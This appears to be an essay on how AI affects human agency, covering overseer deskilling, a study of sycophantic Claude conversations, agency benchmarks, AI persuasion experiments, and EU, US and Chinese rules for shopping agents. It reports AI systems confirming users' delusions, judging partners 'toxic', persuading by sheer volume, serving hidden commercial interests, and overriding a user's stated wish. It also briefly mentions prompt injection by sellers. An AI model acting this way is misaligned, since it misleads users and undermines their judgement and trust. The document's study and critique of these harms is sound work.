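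Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use findings like these to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than its user can follow, so she relies on shortcuts. She does less of the work herself, and her judgement weakens. Developers may then train the next version on her hasty approvals, which rewards agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

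The paper argues for a position and reports no new data. Researchers have measured the shortcuts and some of the lapses in attention. The training loop is a conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". The evidence also doesn't fully support the slogan, because most of it concerns people who let AI do their work. Someone who checks an agent's code line by line is still practising, and might learn from it.

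Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise as they happen. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Reviewing plans may be an early adaptation, though it isn't yet clear how well it works.

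### When losing a skill is harmless

Romańczyk, one of the Polish researchers, told MedPage Today (2025) that the doctors resembled drivers who can't find their way without Google Maps. One could reply that if a tool is good enough, losing the skill it replaces frees people to learn something else. Hardly any sailors can navigate by the stars, for example, but satellite navigation gets them to port more reliably than the stars did.

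Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer searches for polyps frame by frame can focus more on exposing the hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider the change safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

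A missing tool is the easiest of these to handle, because people notice it. The US Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation in the 2010s, partly because an enemy can jam satellite signals. A misleading tool is worse, because a sailor can see that her screen is blank but won't notice a false position unless she has another way to check it. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) made a similar point about scale, saying that if AI finds more cancer, few people will care how, but an unsupervised AI with a bias could repeat the same mistake everywhere.

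The reply is weakest for overseers. A driver who follows directions still chooses where to go, so she loses little agency if she forgets how to read a map. But an overseer's job is to judge the machine, and if she can no longer do that, her veto is a formality, even if the machine is nearly always right.

Not every supervisor needs to keep the skill, however. A hospital could have a few doctors keep practicing without the AI and audit its work. The other doctors would then depend on those few, which is tolerable only if the auditors are independent and there are enough of them to replace one who is wrong.

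### What a regulator could require

The EU's requirement to appoint competent overseers could be extended to maintaining their skills. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule some work without AI and to separately audit results with and without it.

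Unaided practice may not be enough, though. The Polish doctors worked without AI on about 47% of their patients after the tool arrived, and their unassisted detection rate still fell. If the fall was deskilling, working without the tool about half the time didn't prevent it. Unaided practice on real patients also puts them at risk. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that holds in ordinary clinics, about eight more patients in every hundred would leave a practice day with an undetected adenoma. Simulators avoid this risk but can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen.

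Aviation offers a precedent. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a non-binding safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate, after flight data showed an increase in handling errors. In the same exchange of letters as van de Sande's, Budzyń and two co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who fly fewer approaches, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. This supports requiring recent practice, but it doesn't test the 2013 guidance, because the study compared pilots with different jobs rather than pilots before and after the alert.

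Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include breaks and rotation between tasks, which are cheap and which an inspector can verify from a rota. But these mainly reduce fatigue. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh, so they would have missed roughly five in six even if they had stayed fully rested. Showing supervisors fewer, more important prompts would probably help more.

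Another proposal is to have the overseer record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. A recruiter would rank the applicants first, and a programmer would write down how she would solve the problem. This keeps her practising on real cases, prevents the machine's answer from anchoring hers, and leaves a record of how often they disagree. It also uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and an overseer in a hurry could enter an answer without considering the case. The requirement makes most sense for rare, serious decisions, such as dismissals.

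Regulators could also test overseers by planting known errors in the machine's output and counting how many the overseers catch. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planting only a few errors, in a separate test, would avoid most of that problem. Mitchell and colleagues worry that employers would use such monitoring to rate their staff, so a rule would have to restrict how the results are used.

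All these remedies aim to preserve a person's existing skill, which may not be enough to check a more skilled machine. Bainbridge called the task impossible when a company installs a computer because human judgement is inadequate, then asks a human which of its decisions to accept. She thought the operator could at most judge whether the computer's decisions were "acceptable" at some more general level. For a coding agent, that might mean checking whether the finished program does what its users wanted, which people can do without being able to write the code.

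## Rules for chat assistants: what 1.5 million conversations show

Someone who asks a chatbot whether her boyfriend is manipulating her can't test the answer the way a programmer who can't follow an agent's code can still try out the finished program. The answer may change what she believes about him, what treatment she thinks she should accept and what she does next, and she has to assess it with the same judgement it is influencing.

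In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs of this kind of influence. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which holds data that outsiders can't normally see. The team found that seriously worrying conversations were rare, but users tended to like them. That preference makes it risky to leave the problem to companies and their customers.

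### How the study measured disempowerment

Under the study's definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a resident has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about the wildlife. She might also let it draft a public comment that misstates her view because she is short of time.

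This is close to what Prunkl calls authenticity, with accurate beliefs added. It leaves out a person's effect on the world, so the resident would count as fully empowered even if the council threw her comment away.

A transcript seldom reveals what a user really values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for harm. A doctor could harm a patient because she controls his treatment and much of what he understands about his illness, but whether she does depends on how she uses that control. A man who lets Claude write every message to his girlfriend gives it a similar kind of control, even if each message happens to say what he means. The study counted harm as *actual* only if the transcript contained some sign of it, such as a user who acted on a false belief or later said he regretted sending a message.

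Claude models did most of the reading, which protected users' privacy:

1. The researchers drew 1,499,397 random conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and left 110,233.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on the three forms of distortion. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic was mild, for example, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot was severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm likelier: deference to the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.
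3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs of actual harm.
4. Opus described what happened in each conversation, and software grouped similar descriptions so that the researchers could read summaries of the groups.

To validate Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, 350 ratings in all. Opus matched the person's rating exactly in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. The 96% is less impressive than it looks because, with only four levels, random guesses would be within one level 62.5% of the time if the true ratings were evenly spread.

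The small validation sample is a bigger problem for the rarest category. Opus rated 0.076% of all conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs, which is about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those it analyzed. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to just 0.5% of the conversations it analyzed, about half of the severe ratings would be false alarms, and a test on 50 conversations could not detect an error rate that low. The screening model also made errors in the other direction, discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate check. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

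### What the conversations contained

| What the AI might distort | Severe potential | Actual distortion detected |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column isn't a subset of the one before it, because the search for actual harm also covered conversations with moderate potential.

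Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development. Software made up roughly 40% of all use, which lowers the overall rate. Even so, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, if its users and answers resembled Claude's.

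In these conversations, Claude agreed with users' false beliefs more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. Some users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them and asked Claude whether they were crazy. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users built further suspicions on its replies. In conversations about romantic relationships, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. It also wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users who sent such messages later wrote that "it wasn't me".

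Most users whose beliefs Claude had distorted expressed no regret. This is to be expected, because people who recognise a belief as false no longer hold it. Counting complaints would therefore miss most of this harm.

The study calls its figures for actual harm a probable lower bound, because users who regret a decision may never come back to tell the chatbot. That is reasonable, although misclassification could push the figures either way. More fundamentally, the study has no comparison group. A friend who has heard only one side may also call the boyfriend toxic, and a man who believes his colleagues are plotting against him may find people online who agree. The transcripts can't show what these users would have believed or done without Claude. They also come from one company's customers in a single week, and each conversation is viewed in isolation, so a user who discussed the advice with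 her sister and rejected it looks the same as one who followed it.

### Why it matters that users approved

Sharma and colleagues separately analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average, and this held for all three forms of distortion. The share was also above average when users had actually come to hold false beliefs. It was well below average only when the transcript showed distorted actions or value judgements, which the researchers often recognised by the user's regret.

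These ratings matter because developers use people's approval to train assistants. Typically, they collect people's preferences between answers, train a *preference model* to predict those preferences, and reward the assistant for answers that this model scores highly. If people like hearing that they are right, training can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter and agree with people rather than tell them the truth.

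The researchers tested whether one of these preference models favoured disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then picked the reply that the preference model scored highest out of two, then four, and so on. If the model favoured disempowering answers, their share of the picks should have risen with more replies to choose from, but it hardly changed in either direction. On this evidence, the preference model neither corrected the problem nor made Claude more deferential, despite what the thumbs-up figures might suggest.

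Competition could have a stronger effect than training. Suppose one assistant tells a man that he has little evidence of a plot against him, while a rival tells him that he has uncovered one. He can switch to the rival in a minute, and the honest company loses a customer. Nobody has shown that this happens on a large scale, and a thumbs up is much weaker evidence of it than a cancelled subscription. But if it does, a company that protects its users' judgement will lose customers to rivals that don't, and a rule that binds them all would remove that disadvantage.

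### HumanAgencyBench

A regulator would need a way to check whether an assistant complies with such a rule. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) offers a prototype that tests six behaviours, each with 500 messages from simulated users. A language model, GPT-4.1, wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour and scored their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups and took the most typical message from each. Another model, o3, marked every assistant's replies out of ten, deducting points for each fault it found from a set list.

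The benchmark covers 25 models from five companies. These are the scores, out of 100, of a leading model from each:

| What the assistant should do | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 (Thinking) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question when a request lacks crucial information | 62 | 81 | 11 | 78 | 3 |
| Help with a user's unusual values without steering her to conventional ones | 35 | 56 | 61 | 54 | 66 |
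| Correct a false statement unprompted | 79 | 85 | 26 | 67 | 36 |
| Hand an important life decision back to the user | 58 | 44 | 50 | 14 | 47 |
| Guide a student without giving the answer away | 62 | 33 | 48 | 32 | 24 |
| Decline to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 24 | 16 | 20 | 15 | 41 |

No company's models did well on every measure. Anthropic's had the best overall record and averaged 59.5 on handing decisions back to the user, against 17.8 for those of Elon Musk's xAI. But Anthropic's averaged only 25.1, the lowest of the five companies, on respecting unusual values, such as caring more about palindromes than about money. Both results may come from a readiness to push back, which would lead a model to refuse to decide whether someone should quit her job and also to argue with her unusual values. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the reverse pattern in xAI's Grok, which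 does well where supporting agency means following instructions and badly where it means resisting them. A bare rule to "respect the user's autonomy" would therefore give a developer little guidance, because it sometimes requires compliance and sometimes resistance.

People also disagree about which answers support agency. When 468 people marked 900 replies, the average agreement between one person and the rest was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The o3 model's marks matched the average human mark better, at 0.58. That suggests the automatic marking is usable, but it doesn't settle whether the marking scheme is right. The last behaviour in the table is especially debatable, since some people want a chatbot as a companion and would see a refusal as a limit on their agency.

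The tests consist of single messages, but many of the worst conversations with Claude ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges. The newest models in the benchmark date from August 2025, so its scores are weak evidence of how current assistants behave. Sturgeon and colleagues also advise developers not to treat the scores as a target, so a regulator who required a high score would be going against their advice.

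### Persuasion by volume

An assistant can also change people's minds on purpose if its operator tells it to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI does this. The UK AI Security Institute and Oxford researchers first published the preprint in June and have since added a follow-up survey. In their first experiment, people rated a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them. Nobody told them which it was.

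The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Some debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could see what the AI would have written in their place. They still trailed it by about four points.

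The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. This restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false.

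In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking with AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. One conversation with a stranger's chatbot therefore doesn't permanently change people's views, but the experiments don't show what happens to somebody who talks to the same assistant every day, as many people do.

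The results cast doubt on two obvious rules, requiring labels on AI-written messages and banning false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labels didn't make such messages less persuasive. A ban on false claims would be worth having because it would protect people's beliefs, but an assistant could still overwhelm them with true claims that all favour one side. A limit on length and speed removed the advantage in the experiment, but it would also make assistants less useful, and participants felt they had learned less from the restricted version.

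### Company principles, the AI Act and China's rules

AI companies write their own rules for how their models behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Developers can generate training examples from these documents, so the rules can apply in every conversation, which is more than any inspector could cover. But a company can change its models' behaviour whenever it likes. In HumanAgencyBench, the Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 on declining close relationships with users, and the Claude 4 models that followed scored between 12 and 24. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that companies have incentives to stop building models that refuse. Whatever the reason, users chose neither the original limit nor its removal, unlike Andrea, who told Bob to keep the keys to her alcohol cupboard.

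Legislation can make it harder for a company to abandon a rule. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. Such a ban suits an app designed to exploit people. It is harder to apply to the Claude conversations, in which users asked for a verdict and the assistant gave them the one they wanted. Anthropic gains nothing obvious when a user believes his family is spying on him. A regulator would have to decide whether unintended flattery that users rate highly counts as manipulation. The persuasive AI in the British experiments raises a similar difficulty, because it was instructed to provide information.

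China's rules go further, at least on paper. Five government agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services in April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures respond to what the law firm Latham & Watkins describes as rapid growth in AI companion apps. Providers may not make users emotionally dependent in ways that could distort their real relationships, or manipulate them emotionally into irrational decisions (World Internet Conference, 2026). Limits on content for minors are stricter. Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave the service (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*).

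The rule on dependency addresses a harm that a ban on manipulation alone does not, because dependency can develop without any deceptive message. The exit rule also protects the option to leave, although a user who feels unable to live without her companion can't use it.

However, the measures may miss many of the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), they apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. That clearly includes a companion app, but it might not include a general assistant that drafts a break-up message. In *Precision Regulation of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services*, an article in a Chinese university journal, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the measures for loose definitions and for not making clear which companies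 have which duties.

The vague wording also gives officials a lot of discretion over which decisions count as "irrational". The measures aim to protect national security as well as individual rights, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). A provider that wants to avoid trouble might steer users away from any choice the authorities dislike, which would replace one outside influence on users' judgement with another. The rules have been in force for less than three months, so it is too early to know how officials will use them or whether users have become less dependent.

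### Adults who choose to defer

A more fundamental objection is that users didn't ask for this protection. Those in the flagged conversations were mostly adults who wanted a verdict and were pleased with the one they got. People have long asked priests, mothers and newspaper columnists what to do. If a woman would rather have Claude decide whether she should leave her boyfriend, a rule that makes it leave the decision to her overrides her choice in order to protect her agency.

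Sharma and colleagues accept part of this. They don't consider deference inherently harmful, and they acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its values for the user's may disempower her even if it is designed to help. The same applies to an assistant that urges independence on someone who doesn't value it.

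The objection that such rules are paternalistic is much weaker for false beliefs. A man who asks an assistant whether his colleagues are plotting against him wants to know if they are. He hasn't chosen to be deceived, and if there is no sign of a plot, telling him so answers his question. Requiring assistants not to confirm unfounded claims is no more paternalistic than requiring butchers to use accurate scales.

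The objection is strong for value judgements. There may be no correct answer about how much neglect to put up with in a marriage, and a user may reasonably want an opinion before she makes up her mind. But she may come to defer without ever deciding to, one question at a time, until she asks whether to shower or eat first, as some of Claude's users did. She exercises agency in deciding to rely on an adviser if she knows what she is giving up and can take it back. A thumbs up at the end of a conversation is poor evidence that she knows what she is giving up or that she can take it back.

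*Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (Xin, 2026) contrasts two legal responses. New York and California mostly let users decide what relationship they want with an AI, but step in for extremes such as suicide and self-harm. China, whose rules were still a draft when Xin compared them, treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. The American approach respects the woman who knows what she wants but does little for the one who is drifting. The Chinese approach might help the woman who is drifting, but it treats both as vulnerable.

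A rule could distinguish between them by setting a default that the user can change. When asked a serious personal question, an assistant might first ask what matters to the user, then give its verdict if she still wants one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants also check in with users periodically. A woman who worries about her own reliance could go further and tell her assistant to withhold verdicts for a month, much as Andrea did with her keys. But users might learn to dismiss the assistant's question without reading it, as programmers do with approval prompts.

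Stronger protection is easier to justify for children and for people in acute crisis. About one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, and the study argues that in such cases immediate safety should come before empowerment. But identifying these people is difficult. Dong and Wang want the law to take users' mental state into account when it defines who is vulnerable. A company would then have to assess the mental health of everyone who confides in its product, and people who know that may stop confiding.

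For other adults, a company could check whether its defaults respect their choices by asking them again later. A user who still endorses the assistant's advice three months after leaving her boyfriend gives much better evidence than one who liked the answer on the night she got it. Her endorsement still isn't conclusive if the assistant kept telling her she was right during those months.

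## AI agents that buy and negotiate for one person

When an assistant only recommends a hotel, the user still has to book it, which gives her at least one more chance to think. A shopping agent can read the listings, pick a hotel, accept the terms and pay, so she may have spent €2,800 before she hears about it. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, points out in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that current consumer law assumes a human makes these decisions.

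Most people don't want AI to make purchases for them yet. In one survey that UK regulators cite, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). How much control consumers keep by placing the order themselves depends on how far the AI's comparison has already determined what they buy.

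### Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act proposal

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (11 November 2026) would regulate these agents in the EU. The European Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions when the Commission published it, and the rules would apply only 12 months after a final text enters into force. Article 26 covers companies that offer consumers software that can conclude contracts for them, whether the software is a retailer's own assistant or an independent agent that buys from many shops. It does not cover financial services.

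William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how the article would work. The first time a consumer uses an agent, she has to choose one of three settings:

- she confirms every contract the agent proposes;
- she confirms only certain contracts, by criteria she sets herself, such as a maximum price;
- she confirms none, and the agent buys on its own.

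She can change the setting whenever she likes. If the agent has to ask her, it must first show her basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

If the company behind the agent is paid for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she has chosen not to confirm anything. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that Christoph Busch, a legal scholar whose work the Commission drew on, sees the disclosure duty as a way to stop agents becoming "double agents".

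It isn't clear how far this rule extends. The law firm Bristows asks whether a commission the seller pays only after a completed sale is a payment "for proposing" the contract. Even if it isn't, the commission gives the company an obvious interest in the sale, so the broader wording may cover it. A retailer has such an interest in everything it sells, so on a strict reading its own assistant could never buy from its catalogue without asking.

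### One holiday under the three settings

Someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, "not every choice the agent makes", as PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) puts it. Suppose a nurse asks an agent for a week by the sea in July for under €3,000. Someone has to set the aim and the criteria, choose which options she sees, and give the final consent.

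| | She confirms everything | She confirms contracts over €500 | She confirms nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
| Criteria | Nurse sets a few, agent guesses the rest | Nurse sets a few, agent guesses the rest | Nurse sets a few, agent guesses the rest |
| Options she sees | Agent selects them | Agent selects them, for large purchases only | None before the purchase |
| Final consent | Nurse | Nurse for the flight and hotel, agent for the airport transfer and boat trip | Agent, unless it has a conflict of interest |

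The settings mainly change the last row. Even if the nurse confirms everything, the agent may have compared 400 hotels and shown her one. She can refuse it, but then she gets the agent's second choice and never learns about the guesthouse she would have preferred. The article requires companies to provide tools for adjusting what the agent looks for. These help with the criteria she remembers, but she forgot to mention that she can't sleep near a nightclub.

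The middle setting depends on a well-chosen criterion. Lewis Silkin reports that consumers worry most about high stakes and actions they can't undo, so price, the obvious criterion, may not be enough. A refundable €600 flight may need less of the nurse's attention than a €90 boat trip she can't cancel. If she confirms everything to be safe, she may develop approval fatigue, as programmers do with coding agents.

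Under the conflict rule, she learns that the hotel on her screen paid to be there, but not that another hotel refused to pay and so never appeared. Requiring the agent to list a few of the options it rejected, with the reasons, would give her something to compare.

Sellers can also influence the selection by deceiving the agent. They might use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page that the agent mistakes for instructions from its user. The proposal bans online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, but William Fry notes that it doesn't mention merchants who manipulate a consumer's agent. The proposal's general rules may cover these merchants, depending on whether the agent's decision legally counts as the consumer's.

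### How often people change a setting

A default is whatever applies if a person does nothing. The Commission considers some defaults unfair enough to ban. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal's blacklist includes pre-ticked boxes used to infer consent to pay for extra products. Article 26 makes the consumer choose at the start instead of setting a default.

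In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they had to opt out, 82% remained donors, and when they had to choose with no default, 79% agreed. This suggests that a company that could set the default for its agent would have a lot of influence over how much people delegate.

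After the first day, however, the nurse's own choice becomes the default for every later purchase. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea documented similar inertia in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), after an American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. A substantial fraction kept both the company's default contribution rate and its default fund, although few employees hired before the change had chosen that combination. The nurse at least chose her own setting, but she did so before seeing the agent buy anything.

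Neither study involved shopping agents, and a bad purchase might prompt people to reconsider. In another survey that Lewis Silkin describes, 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. But the nurse would not notice if her agent always picked a slightly worse hotel than it could have found, so she may keep the third setting for years. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) mentions time limits among the criteria a consumer can set. The law could go further and make full autonomy expire after a year, so that she has to choose again.

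### Senator Warner's duty of loyalty

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), an American bill, puts more weight on the agent's duties than on the user's confirmation. Senator Warner released a discussion draft in June. He introduced the bill on 21 July, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Under the draft, an agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records she can inspect. It may not use her data for advertising. No contract or "form of user consent" can waive these duties.

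Suppose a hotel offers the nurse's agent a €100 commission. Under the EU proposal, the agent discloses the payment and she decides. Under Warner's draft, the agent may not steer her to that hotel if it is a worse choice for her, even with her consent. But if the hotel is the best choice, the draft's list of duties doesn't require the agent to mention the commission.

The American approach better protects someone who clicks "yes" without reading. But it would also stop the nurse from choosing a free AI agent that uses her data for advertising, even if she understood the bargain and preferred it to a monthly fee.

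The draft would also let people bring their own agent to any online platform with more than 50 million American customers. The platform would have to admit the agent on fair and non-discriminatory terms and keep any fees reasonably proportionate to its costs and risks. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, traces the idea to the 1996 law that made American phone companies let customers keep their numbers when switching to a rival. A shopper who can use another agent instead of the platform's depends less on the platform's goodwill.

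The EU proposal would stop merchants from forcing consumers to use an agent, but merchants could still shut agents out. Amazon tried to shut out Comet, the shopping agent of the AI company Perplexity, and obtained a preliminary injunction. In August 2026 a US appeals court vacated the injunction, holding on the record before it that, under the federal computer fraud law, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The ruling helps agents against one kind of lawsuit, but it doesn't require shops to admit them.

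Loyalty is also hard to verify. Goodman calls it a very hard technical problem, because even well-meaning providers may not fully control what their agents do. The nurse can't tell whether her hotel was the best of 400. An auditor could compare the bookings from thousands of identical requests, submitted with and without a commission on offer.

The American bill doesn't say who pays for an honest mistake, and the EU proposal leaves that to 27 national legal systems. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than she expected.

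### What a perfectly loyal agent could still take away

Suppose engineers solve these problems and the nurse's agent does exactly what she intends. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that a superhuman AI of this kind would still deplete her agency. People form intentions in response to their surroundings, and an AI that helps with every decision becomes a large part of those surroundings. Definitions of alignment usually ignore this influence and refer only to what people intend or would approve of. Even without seeking power, the AI favours goals that are easy to satisfy, and the nurse gradually loses the others, though she may feel as much in control as ever.

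Their formal account builds on Sen and Pettit, defining agency as the ability to select goals that serve one's well-being, free from domination and with the means to achieve them. *G* is the set of goals open to a person. A function *F* computes her total agency from what each goal contributes, and a function *K* updates the total after an action *a*. If the action removes or weakens a goal, it incurs a penalty *U*, which designers can set high enough to rule out any loss. The full version counts everyone the action affects.

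An intent-aligned system picks the action with the highest expected value given what the person intends. An agency-preserving system, in simplified form, picks the action that maximises reward(*a*) − *U*(*a*). Suppose the nurse would get 10 units of enjoyment from her usual resort and 9 from somewhere new, but another year at the resort would weaken her interest in everywhere else, which carries a penalty *U* of 2. The first system books the resort because 10 is more than 9. The second subtracts the penalty, which reduces the resort's score to 8, and books somewhere new.

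A reader of their online summary objected that people typically value keeping their options open, so an AI that learned human values properly would protect that. The reply was that agency needs priority and probably has to stand outside ordinary optimisation. If it is only one value among many, the system keeps trading a little of it for something easier to deliver. Human values are also flexible enough that people might not resist this loss.

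Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the process with a simulation. Human-like agents repeatedly choose among four actions that yield the same reward in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random. An AI works out the best action at each moment and nudges that action's value upwards, in one version with 1/200 of the force of the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the agents come to choose a single action almost exclusively. The same happens if the AI's knowledge of their values is not updated after the start.

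Such a weak nudge can have this effect because random movements largely cancel out, while a steady push adds up. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, a value typically ends up about 100 from where it started. A push of 1/200 in the same direction at every step moves it by 50. Each gain also makes the AI more likely to recommend that action again. But the result depends on the simulations' assumptions, including that people have no taste for variety and no friends who recommend something else. Mitelut and colleagues call the simulations "relatively trivial".

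The simulated humans also may not have lost anything. They earn much more reward with the AI than without it, and a person who always picks the same resort could still pick another. Her options shrink only if the AI changes the world as well as her habits. For instance, if millions of agents book the same resorts, small guesthouses could close, and she could no longer choose one.

Their remedy is harder to accept than their diagnosis. They expect people's judgements to become unreliable once AI can shape them, so they want AI systems, not humans, to evaluate how AI affects people. The nurse would then depend on a machine's estimate of how free she is, with no effective way to dispute it. That is hard to reconcile with their own definition of agency, which includes non-domination. In the example above, the agent would also refuse her the resort she asked for.

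### When the hotel has an agent too

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that giving everybody a personally loyal AI would help somewhat but wouldn't be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people. He reasons that companies and states will also have AI representatives, and that theirs will probably be stronger.

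Big companies can already hire better lawyers than a nurse can. But people still do the thinking on both sides, so she might be cleverer than the person she negotiates with. Once AI does the thinking, a company can buy far more of it than she can. Companies also lose information and time whenever their staff have to coordinate. Replacing staff with AI removes those losses, so a company may gain more from AI than she does.

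Limiting every agent to the same intelligence wouldn't fully solve this, because a company's many agents can share information and pursue one strategy, while each person's agent has a different client. Suppose 300 guests find that their hotel is next to a building site, and the chain would have to pay them €900 each if at least 200 of them brought a joint claim. The chain offers €950 to the first 150 who settle privately. An agent loyal to one guest accepts, since €950 is more than €900. That leaves too few guests for a joint claim, and the other 150 get €300 each. Although every agent was loyal to its client, the guests average €625 instead of €900.

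One reader replied that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. In the hotel case, the 300 agents could find one another in seconds and commit to rejecting private offers. This reply works if the guests authorise such commitments and the agents can trust one another to keep them. Warner's draft might make this harder, because an agent could share its user's data only as needed for the service she delegated. She would have to include collective bargaining in that service.

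The same reader suggested that advanced technology could let people leave a society that disempowers them and live in space colonies, or that AIs which valued humans might look after them as people look after pets. Space colonies would give people a real, though remote, alternative. People looked after like pets would still lack agency, since even a well-treated pet doesn't decide where it lives.

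Another reader proposed that the government give each citizen an equally powerful AI representative, and that these representatives debate under fixed rules in a giant parliament. The government would have to ban more powerful private AI, or the rich and the reckless would gain an advantage. A third reader asked why companies would do anything catastrophic for their own shareholders. This incentive protects people only to the extent that they own shares, and a shareholder who receives dividends may still have no influence on what the company does.

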